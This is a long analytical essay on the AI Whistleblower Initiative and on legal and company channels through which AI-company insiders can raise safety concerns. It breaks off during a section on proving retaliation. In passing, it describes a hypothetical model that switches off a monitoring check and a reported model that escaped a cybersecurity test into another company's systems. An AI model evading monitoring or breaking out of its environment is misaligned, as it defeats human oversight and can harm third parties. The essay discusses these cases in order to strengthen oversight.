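# The AI Whistleblower Initiative and its case for AI company insiders as a layer of oversight

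## Why AIWI says employees see the risks first

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small nonprofit that helps insiders at frontier AI companies raise concerns about danger or wrongdoing. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Insiders are employees, contractors, advisers and outside testers whose work gives them non-public knowledge of such a company. AIWI argues for better legal protection for insiders and presses the companies to publish their rules for handling complaints. It bases this work on the claim that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these companies, so the first person to spot a dangerous development will probably be someone who works there.

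AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, was a volunteer researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now defunct Oxford centre for the study of large-scale risks, before he became a management consultant and started a software business. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that the idea dated from mid-2023 and that the main research began in early 2024, when he started interviewing what would be 170 AI governance researchers and a smaller number of insiders. The project was called OAISIS until 2025. Under that name it launched Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously. In the announcement, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), Koch described AI researchers and engineers as "on the frontlines". He runs the project with Maximilian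 Nebl, another former tech entrepreneur. Its host is Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a German organisation that the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *About AIWI* describes as one of the oldest whistleblower support nonprofits in the world. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, told listeners that he had made modest donations and helped to raise funds. His interview with Koch is friendly, so it is not a neutral source.

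Koch uses "whistleblowing" to mean an insider raising a concern, often over the heads of managers, because he or she wants the problem put right. This is broader than the Edward Snowden case that many people associate with the word. An insider can use an internal channel to reach someone in the company, such as a senior manager, a compliance office or the board, an external channel to reach a regulator or another government body, or a public channel to reach the press or the public at large. Labenz thought of these as the rungs of a ladder, with more personal risk at each step up. Koch agreed that most insiders see it that way, though the law does not always require them to use the channels in that order. He cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that more than 70% of the people who reported to the agency had tried inside their company first.

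### The events of 2024

While Koch was doing his interviews, several examples came from OpenAI. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had taken security concerns to its board, and Koch says it punished him partly for doing so. It then emerged that OpenAI had been presenting departing staff with non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with about $2 million in equity at stake. Because the equity was pay that staff had already earned, the agreements put pressure on them to stay silent even after they left, and those with the most equity had the most to lose. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns only after Kokotajlo and others had made the practice known.

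On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others put their names, or at least their job histories, to an open letter. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI staff among the thirteen, and six people who stayed anonymous. The other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

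- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no threats to vested pay for making it;
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
- a culture in which staff may voice such criticism openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories kept the right to go public while a company had no adequate anonymous process, but they accepted that once one existed, staff should use it first.

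### The argument

The letter also contains most of the reasoning AIWI relies on. Ganz and Koch added the part about regulators two years later, in a guide for lawmakers. The full argument is as follows.

1. AI companies hold information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are, and outsiders do not have it.
2. Nobody can rely on the companies to volunteer it. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and, as of 2024, had only weak duties to tell governments anything.
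3. Regulators lack either the access or the expertise to find it for themselves.
4. Employees have it, because they do the work.
5. Employees therefore need safe ways to speak.

This argument best fits internal deployment, in which a company uses a model itself before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The model might write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Suppose that over some weeks a few engineers notice it switching off a monitoring check that slows it down. The company has the logs, but it is racing competitors, nothing has gone wrong yet, and disclosure would risk delay. Customers and academics have no access to the model, and a regulator who does not know it exists will not know what to ask for. If the engineers keep quiet, or their manager dismisses the concern, the information will go no further.

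Koch said in 2025 that no regulation covered this area and that the people building the systems were often unsure what was acceptable. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives the state some information about those risks, but the companies write the summaries themselves.

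Labenz's own experience comes close to a real example. In late 2022 he was one of perhaps two dozen outside people testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, months before the public knew of it. He found the model a huge leap over its predecessor. OpenAI then gave him a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and he found it trivially easy to break. His contacts would not answer his questions, so he went to the board. The member he spoke to was confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which suggested to Labenz that the board was not well informed. OpenAI then removed him from the programme, on the grounds that he had discussed the matter with people outside the company.

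So a tester knew something that a board member apparently did not, which is good support for the first and fourth premises. But Labenz also had no idea how the model had been trained or what safety work was going on elsewhere in the company, and he spent much of the episode trying to work out whether he should be worried at all. He concluded that GPT-4 itself was not dangerous enough to do irreversible damage, and that the real problem was the widening gap between capability and control. The fourth premise is plausible if it means that the relevant facts are spread among the staff, but much less plausible if it means that any one employee will have enough of them to recognise a danger.

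The phrase "access or expertise" in the third premise combines two problems with different remedies. If regulators lack only access, an employee who talks to them solves the problem. If they lack expertise, they may not understand what the employee tells them. Koch gives the example of an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the inner workings of models, who must tell a state attorney general about something she cannot explain herself. He calls this "tough". *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) accepts that an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as protection for the people who make them. This qualifies the argument's conclusion, because safe ways to speak do not provide much oversight unless someone competent receives the reports.

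### Promises between rivals

Koch's interest in whistleblowing grew out of a concern about arms races, not the points above. In 2023 he worried that companies racing one another would skip safety work, and he was looking for ways to make their promises believable. He considered whistleblowing and tracing who has how much computing power, and others took up the tracing.

The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games. Suppose two companies each promise to hold back new models until they have passed certain tests. Each would keep its promise if it were sure the other would, and each stands to lose a great deal if the other cheats. Over many rounds the arrangement can hold, because a company that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating, but this works only if the cheating is discovered. Roughly, a company does better by keeping its promise when the chance of exposure, multiplied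 by the loss exposure would bring, is greater than the gain from cheating. Employees who feel able to talk raise the chance of exposure.

A rival learns nothing from a complaint to another company's board, or from a confidential report to a regulator unless the regulator then does something visible. I think the prospect of such reports can still reassure the rival, provided it believes that cheating would probably lead to one and that unpleasant consequences would follow. But this again depends on the regulator, and the rival has to be confident that the other company's staff would speak up.

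### The fraud figures

AIWI looks to other industries for evidence that insiders find what others miss. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Their footnote leads to a 2018 law review article, whose author took the figures from a newspaper story and described the 40% as tips from employees. The figures closely match those in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2016 survey, *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, which found that tips uncovered 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%.

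However, only about half of those tips came from employees. The rest came from customers, suppliers and others. The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), shows much the same pattern. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of employees' contribution.

| | 2016 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that a tip brought to light | 39.1% | 43% |
| Share of tips from employees | 51.5% | 55% |
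| Employee tips as a share of all cases (calculated) | about 20% | about 24% |
| Cases that internal audit found | 16.5% | 15% |
| Cases that management review found | 13.4% | 13% |

In both editions, another 14% of tips were anonymous, and some of those must also have come from employees. If all of them did, the calculated shares would rise to about 26% and 30%. The employиee share is therefore still larger than internal audit's, but by much less than AIWI's comparison of 40% with 16.5% implies.

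The figures also describe tips, but Ganz and Koch use them as evidence that legal protections work. ACFE's 2,402 cases come from 143 countries and territories with widely differing laws, and tips can come from customers, who have no job at the organisation to protect. The older edition offers somewhat better evidence that the reporting channel matters. In it, tips uncovered 47.3% of cases at organisations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without. This difference is still hard to interpret, because large organisations are far more likely to have hotlines and may differ in other ways that encourage tips. "40% of fraud" should also be 40% of the fraud that somebody detected and a professional then investigated, since nobody knows how much was never found.

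In AI, as in fraud, people near the work notice things that scheduled checks miss, even in firms with auditors. But in occupational fraud, which ACFE defines as enriching oneself by misusing the employer's resources, the employer is the victim and usually wants to know. An AI employee who thinks a model is unsafe, by contrast, may be objecting to a decision that the company's leaders made on purpose and expect to profit from.

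Fraud is also a known offence, and an investigator who receives a tip can trace the money and establish whether any is missing. When a model behaves oddly in internal use, there may be no law against what the company is doing and no agreed test of whether the model is dangerous, so competent people may still disagree after an investigation. The survey measures how known frauds were discovered, not how many tips were right, so the 43% would be the same even if false alarms were common. For AI, where it is much harder to judge whether something is wrong, the rate of false alarms is one of the most important things to know.

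Timing is another difference. The typical fraud in the 2026 edition had run for twelve months before anyone detected it. A year is a long time in AI development, and a warning may be of little use if it comes after the company has trained the next model.

### One layer, or the only one

AIWI makes its claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, insiders are one safeguard among several and are well placed to notice risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* uses the weaker form when it refers to individuals who "may first surface" risks, as do Ganz and Koch when they call for a capable agency alongside insiders. AIWI has also used the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer has holes and the hope is that they don't line up.

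The strong version of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's argument is that employees may be the only people who can see the risks. In a profile on a recruitment site, it calls insiders the "first (and possibly only) signals for catastrophic developments" and, in the same sentence, calls whistleblowers a "backstop". These descriptions are in tension, because a backstop catches what other safeguards have let through, and there are no earlier safeguards if insiders are the only signal.

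A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United* goes further, calling the talent at AI labs society's first and last line of defence. But his argument is mostly about bargaining power, since skilled researchers are scarce and their employers must therefore listen to them. He concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is more modest, listing whistleblower protections as one of several ways to increase transparency, along with third-party evaluations and public information-sharing.

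The modest claim depends very little on the fraud figures and holds even after they are corrected. The strong one is false as a general statement, since outsiders have discovered some incidents themselves. It is most credible for internal deployment, where employees may for a time be the only people who know. But that depends on how much companies keep secret, which laws can change. Hilton and colleagues were careful to call employees "among the few people" who can hold the companies to account, and only for as long as there is no effective government oversight. If governments get regular reports on internal models or send in their own testers, employees will have fewer secrets to reveal, though they will still be the people best able to say whether a report matches what happened.

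## From private doubt to a company's own reporting channel

An insider who notices something odd usually has to decide first whether it matters. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that flagrant cases are easier, since many staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect their employer to fix a glaring fault once someone points it out. Grey areas are much harder. A fairly senior member of one company's safety team told AIWI that their own uncertainty about the severity of risks was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower. Koch suspected this was because they work on narrower problems, though he acknowledged that the sample might be too small.

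### AIWI's survey

AIWI has also run an anonymous survey of insiders. Koch gave the early results in August 2025:

- about half had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks;
- 55% did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had;
- over 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers;
- none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it;
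- all wanted companies to publish their policies.

Koch did not give the number of respondents, and the survey was still open. This matters most for the results of 0% and 100%. Even if a quarter of all insiders trusted the government, a random sample of ten would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. With a sample of fifty, the chance would be about the same if about 6% of insiders trusted it.

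The sample was not random either. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own contacts and later added a public call. People who know AIWI or answer a public call about whistleblowing have probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues. If they cannot name a support organisation, the average engineer is unlikely to do better, which strengthens that result. The results on trust are less convincing, because insiders who already distrust the official routes have more reason to reply.

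A newer survey, designed by AIWI with Coventry University, should be more reliable. It is open to employees of six companies, and AIWI plans to screen out impostors with trivial questions that only someone working there could answer. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet. It also promises respondents "no metadata collection" but lists metadata on how they complete the survey among its checks for fake answers, a contradiction that insiders worried about being identified may well notice.

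### Asking an outsider

AIWI built Third Opinion for people at this stage. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The insider writes a question that would help to show whether the worry is justified, leaving out confidential facts and anything that could identify them or their employer.
2. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. AIWI keeps no email addresses, so they must log back in to look for a reply.
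3. AIWI helps them to sharpen the question, usually on an anonymous call, and the two sides choose independent experts together.
4. AIWI puts the question to experts who have accepted its confidentiality terms, then passes on their answers and any follow-up questions. This can take several weeks.
5. If the insider is still worried, AIWI can refer them to a support organisation, where they can share confidential details under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

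In AIWI's worked example, an employee called Tom is uneasy because his company does not publish its evaluations of its models. He first asks whether it should. AIWI helps him ask instead under what circumstances a company ought to publish and what leading companies have done before. He then applies the answers to what he knows and tries to persuade his team.

The referral in the last step goes through AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of seven support organisations, most of which charge nothing. One of them, Psst, keeps encrypted reports and matches similar ones so that several people can come forward together. This could be especially useful at an AI company, where one employee may hold only part of the evidence. AIWI asks people who want help choosing an organisation not to tell it any details of their concern, because those conversations are not legally privileged and could be disclosed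 in court.

Money is another obstacle. Koch recalled that Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, had to put up about $400,000 for legal costs. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mentions defence grants for AI whistleblowers, but not their size.

Koch did not say how many people had used Third Opinion, and AIWI does not appear to have published a figure since. Without any figures, nobody outside AIWI can tell whether the service has resolved any serious doubts. Low use would not prove that it had failed, since it exists for rare cases.

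### What Labenz could not find out

Labenz, who has donated to AIWI, says he would have used Third Opinion during his testing of GPT-4 if it had existed. Before he went to OpenAI's board, he considered the press but did not know whom to trust, and he feared that publicity would draw more investment into AI and speed up its development. He asked friends in AI safety instead. They agreed that his account sounded concerning, and one suggested the board, since a nonprofit controlled the company. He told his contacts at OpenAI that he was going to approach the board, and they did not object.

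After OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme, he asked whether he could still help METR, an organisation that was also testing the model. OpenAI replied that when it next reviewed METR's access, it would consider whom METR worked with and whether they could be trusted. Labenz took this as an open threat.

A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Labenz changed many of his views. The company was releasing a weaker model first to fix problems, and its safeguards were better than the ones he had tested. He now says that OpenAI's refusal to answer gave him an impression "way worse" than the reality. This is his own account, but it is more believable because it does not flatter him.

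His friends' advice was reasonable given what he could tell them. OpenAI's release plan and the safety work he had not seen would have changed his view, but his friends knew nothing about either. Third Opinion's experts would have had even less information, because he could not have told them about an unannounced model. With only about two dozen testers, even a careful question might have identified him. The service asks for questions that are as specific as possible but vague enough that a knowledgeable colleague could not guess who sent them, and meeting both requirements may be impossible in a hard case.

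I think outside advice can settle questions about what is normal, such as whether an exit agreement is unusually harsh. For a hard technical case, it can usually offer only a conditional answer. In the earlier example of a model that switches off a monitoring check, an expert might say that this is much more serious if no other check would catch the same behaviour. The insider would still have to find out whether another check exists, which may not be possible at a company that restricts information between teams.

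Speed is also a problem, because an answer that takes several weeks could easily arrive too late. Labenz's episode lasted about three months, and he put the gap between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch at six months. Koch believed that METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release.

Third Opinion might still have protected Labenz, since OpenAI said it removed him for talking to outsiders. But the people who could have resolved his doubts worked at OpenAI.

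### Why AIWI starts with the companies

AIWI expects most AI insiders to raise a concern at work first. Its Publish Your Policies campaign page, *AI Companies*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report to Congress, according to which three quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. Koch has applied a similar figure to everyone who goes to the agency, but the report covers only award recipients, whose information had led to penalties. It leaves out people whose company dealt with the problem, people who gave up and people whose tips came to nothing. The figure therefore shows that internal reporting is common among successful whistleblowers in finance, but not how common it is among AI staff or how often it works.

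AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had reported internally first. If three quarters of all reporters did so and the route made no difference, they should make up about three quarters of the cases. The gap suggests that internal reporting is riskier, although the two figures describe different groups, and an employer can hardly retaliate over a confidential tip it never hears about. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels. AIWI, which is trying to improve those channels, does not go that far, but it advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious.

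The campaign began on 30 July 2025, when WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblower organisations, announced its support. At Level 1, the campaign asks a company to publish its whistleblowing policy, including who may report, what they may report, who investigates, how long it takes and how to appeal. At Level 2, it asks the company to publish evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who have since left. AIWI points out that a low number of reports is not necessarily good, since staff may be afraid to report.

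Koch calls the campaign a litmus test, because publishing requires almost nothing of a company. He argues that a company that takes the matter seriously will already have a policy and the figures, and that lacking both is also informative. This is mostly persuasive for the policy document. But AIWI's description of Level 1 also includes a clear statement that the policy gives individuals enforceable rights. Such a statement would give staff grounds to sue, which is a real legal risk for the company and a plausible reason for its lawyers to object. AIWI does not apply this part strictly, since it credits OpenAI with Level 1 while criticising the company for leaving enforceability unclear.

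### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over the agreements that Kokotajlo refused to sign. AIWI reviewed it with outside experts, including the convenor of the international standard on internal whistleblowing systems, and sent the company 13 recommendations. One of its main criticisms was that OpenAI's legal team, whose job is to protect the company, had too much control over reports.

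On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so how much they influenced the changes is unclear.

In the new version of its policy, OpenAI (2026) puts its compliance team in charge of reviewing reports and makes AI safety concerns a separate category. For reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or deliberate breaches of safety rules, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 calendar days of the report. AIWI lists these deadlines among the major improvements, but they don't apply to AI safety concerns. OpenAI tells people who raise those concerns only that compliance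 will let them know when the review has ended.

The review also has a narrow aim, which is to determine whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but it can also conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with it. Under the policy, the process is "not considered a formal investigation". The review would help in a case like Labenz's, where a board member seemed uninformed, but it offers much less to an employee who thinks leaders have knowingly taken too great a risk.

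On the other hand, the policy covers anyone who provides services to OpenAI, which would probably include an outside tester like Labenz. It also lets staff go to a government body at any time without telling the company. AIWI still complains that there is no appeal, that the compliance team's independence is unclear and that the policy mentions no regular figures on how the system performs.

### Anthropic's policy and a legal threat

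Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider. Reports go to the executive responsible for those rules, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published.

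AIWI praised Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is a little generous, because California had passed SB 53, which requires anonymous internal channels, less than three months earlier. Anthropic also promised to review compliance with the policy internally and externally, which AIWI considered another first, but did not promise to publish the results.

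A channel that covers only breaches of the company's own rules becomes less useful as those rules get weaker, even if nobody changes the whistleblowing policy. Once a company drops a promise, its staff can no longer report it for breaking that promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause development in a later version of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

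Another company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch disclosed this in Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Who publishes now

The table combines AIWI's assessments with the Future of Life Institute's findings. The institute has also joined AIWI's campaign, so the two are not fully independent.

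| Company | What it has published | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | January 2026 |
| Meta | Fragments, including a code of conduct | January 2026 |
| xAI | No whistleblowing policy | January 2026 |
| Mistral | Fragments at most | December 2025 |
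| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | No whistleblowing policy | June 2026 |

None of these companies had reached Level 2 by December 2025, and none appears to have done so since. This is more common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Google would dispute its place in the table. In questionnaire answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that it had a public policy and linked to its code of conduct. It added that several internal policies also covered the subject. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that Google's transparency about whistleblowing was an example of progress. AIWI does not count a code of conduct as a whistleblowing policy, and its stricter standard seems right, because an insider needs to know what is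 in the internal policies.

The questionnaire also asked companies with private policies to explain why. xAI left the explanation blank. Anthropic said that it expected to share more soon, and did so the following month. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing. The article suggests that executives fear losing control of their companies or giving staff an excuse to release trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and says that revealing them could affect US national security. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit what staff disclose, but it does not explain why a company would hide its complaints procedure, and OpenAI has published its own.

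The questionnaire answers give a good reason to want the policies themselves. All four companies that answered the question about independence, including OpenAI, chose the strongest option, that their whistleblowing teams could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. But when AIWI read OpenAI's policies, it found no evidence of independent oversight in the 2024 version and could not tell how independent the compliance team was under the 2026 version. Outsiders cannot check xAI's or Google's policies in the same way.

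AIWI accepts that a published policy does not show that a system works, since managers can ignore the policy or punish people informally. The Future of Life Institute, for example, considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

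## The legal protections AIWI proposes

Most US laws that protect whistleblowers in private companies cover only reports of lawbreaking. Many of the dangers that worry AI insiders involve no lawbreaking, so an employee who is fired for correctly reporting a serious risk may have no legal remedy. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

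### What the employee could rely on

The table compares the laws most likely to matter. The federal bill is not yet law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government, or people with authority in the company |
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority in the company |
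| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people with authority in the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended by the AI Act | Workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels or public authorities; the public in some cases |

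According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, the first law is the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It would probably not help here, because although intentionally breaking into another company's computers is a crime, nobody has done so or intends to at the time of the warning. New York's law covers dangers to public health and safety, but most state laws do not. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers dangers, but only for government employees.

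SB 53 comes closer because it names a model evading its developer's control as a risk, which is what the employee fears. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An intrusion into one company's systems might fall well short of that. The employee must also work on safety risks, so an ordinary software engineer who noticed the same problem would probably have no protection under this part of the law. Either of them would have a stronger claim to protection if they could show that the company was breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and Labor Code 1102.5 covers reports of that breach.

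EU law protects more people, but its protection still depends on a breach of the law. Protection for reports about the AI Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026. It works through a directive, so what an employee gets depends partly on national law. The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a danger in an unreleased model. The directive would also do little to stop a company in San Francisco from dismissing someone there.

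The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the Act, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025, before the new protection was due. Insiders can write to it anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch both advised on the channel, which AIWI calls the first in the world to specialise in AI. The channel cannot by itself stop employers from retaliating.

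### The federal bills

The employee would do better under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the employee to work on safety. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs.

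But the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger alone, which is a serious flaw for early warnings. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AIWI's joint analysis with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, want Congress to delete those words. They argue that the whistleblower would have to prove that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also covers conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be such a failure.

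The wording has a worse effect on the first person to notice a problem. If an employee tells a manager about a risk nobody else has seen, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so the employee cannot report that it failed to. Read literally, the bill protects a second warning better than the first. A court might well avoid this result, but deleting the phrase would be simpler.

Congress has three texts with whistleblower protections before it, none of which has become law:

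- The Senate bill and its House companion are still in committee. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, from a law firm that represents employers, says their bipartisan support gives them a better chance than more controversial proposals, but that other business could sidetrack them.
- Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June says that their amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which leaves it available for later consideration but does not adopt it. POGO (2026), a government watchdog, has since called the defence bill "almost done". Whether the amendment will be in the final version is unclear.
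- The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft, dated 2 June, of a much broader AI law. One section forbids retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

The last of these could also take protection away. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. General state laws would stay in force, probably including Labor Code 1102.5. But that statute protects people who report violations, and there would be fewer violations to report if SB 53's safety duties no longer applied. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups made this argument against an earlier push to override state AI laws.

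Sayidali and colleagues consider all three texts a big step forward but see three gaps. The protections begin only after someone has spoken up, cover only people the company pays, and leave unclear what happens to a whistleblower's equity. In their July 2026 guide, Ganz and Koch try to fill these gaps and several others.

### Which warnings the law should cover

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports of danger to public health, safety or national security, however the danger arises. They see SB 53's definition as a minimum. They object to its list of specific ways a catastrophe could happen, because an insider may be the first to notice one that lawmakers did not think of.

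AIWI also proposes a reasonable belief standard, which would protect employees who make an honest mistake if someone with similar expertise would have made it in the same circumstances. Without that standard, employees would have to be certain before speaking, and by then the warning might be useless.

Employers mainly object that such tests are vague. Fisher Phillips warns of complaints based on subjective concerns and of new compliance burdens. Supporters reply that the test is objective, and that judges have applied "substantial and specific danger" to federal employees for decades. In Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2010), for example, a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

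That is a fair answer to employers but less reassuring for AI staff. Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the bill in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* but say it will probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. The imagined employee would have a good case if they had logs of the model probing the limits of its test environment, but a poor one if they had only a general argument that capable models tend to escape. Many AI safety concerns fall between the two, and no court has yet ruled on how speculative a protected report can be.

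A more serious objection is that a broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold accept this, but reply that the bill covers only reports to officials or within the company. Their reply is mostly convincing, but it means the bill would not protect the imagined employee if they warned Hugging Face directly, even though Hugging Face would be best placed to defend itself.

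The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. Existing federal law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law might therefore still face a claim over the trade secrets in the report. Ganz and Koch propose immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, which would remove this risk.

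### Safety staff and outside testers

When a safety tester reports a fault, the employer may argue that the tester was only doing their job and so was not a whistleblower. The guide proposes protecting duty speech, meaning concerns that people raise as part of their work, on the same terms as any other disclosure. Otherwise, the law could exclude the people a company hires to look for danger.

The bill would leave many outside testers unprotected. It covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues give the impression that only the defence amendment does. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Many evaluators work for a separate organisation that tests a model under an unpaid partnership, and some testers are unpaid academics. The AI company pays neither group, so it is not their employer under the bill, which would not stop it from cutting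 off their access when they find something inconvenient.

Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point to Lawson v. FMR (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, to employees of a public company's contractors. Their proposal would probably have covered Labenz when he tested GPT-4, if he had signed an agreement. But the remedies fit unpaid testers badly, because double back pay is worth nothing to them. They would mainly want their access restored, which a court would have to order separately.

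### Contracts that discourage speaking

Under the federal bill, no contract can waive a whistleblower's rights, and employers cannot force retaliation claims into private arbitration first. These provisions would have helped former OpenAI staff who wanted to take concerns to the government. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its exit agreements left other companies free to write similar ones.

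AIWI thinks making such clauses void is not enough, because people obey clauses that no court would enforce. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting partly because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes it an offence to impede someone from reporting to the agency. The SEC can act even if the agreement never silenced anyone, and one of its cases in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty.

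This is one of AIWI's best proposals, since it helps people who are still deciding whether to speak. But the rule works because a well-funded agency looks for bad contracts and punishes companies for them, and AI has no obvious equivalent agency. Gitau and colleagues would let the Secretary of Labor fine companies that break the Act, so the proposal's effect would depend heavily on whether the Labor Department looked for such contracts or waited for complaints.

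### Proving retaliation

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. This account comes from Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger protection, and it does not establish who is right. But the dispute shows why the rules of proof matter, because the company holds most of the records and can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal.

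Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test, which the federal bill already contains.

1. The employee shows that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. It does not have to be the only reason or the main one.
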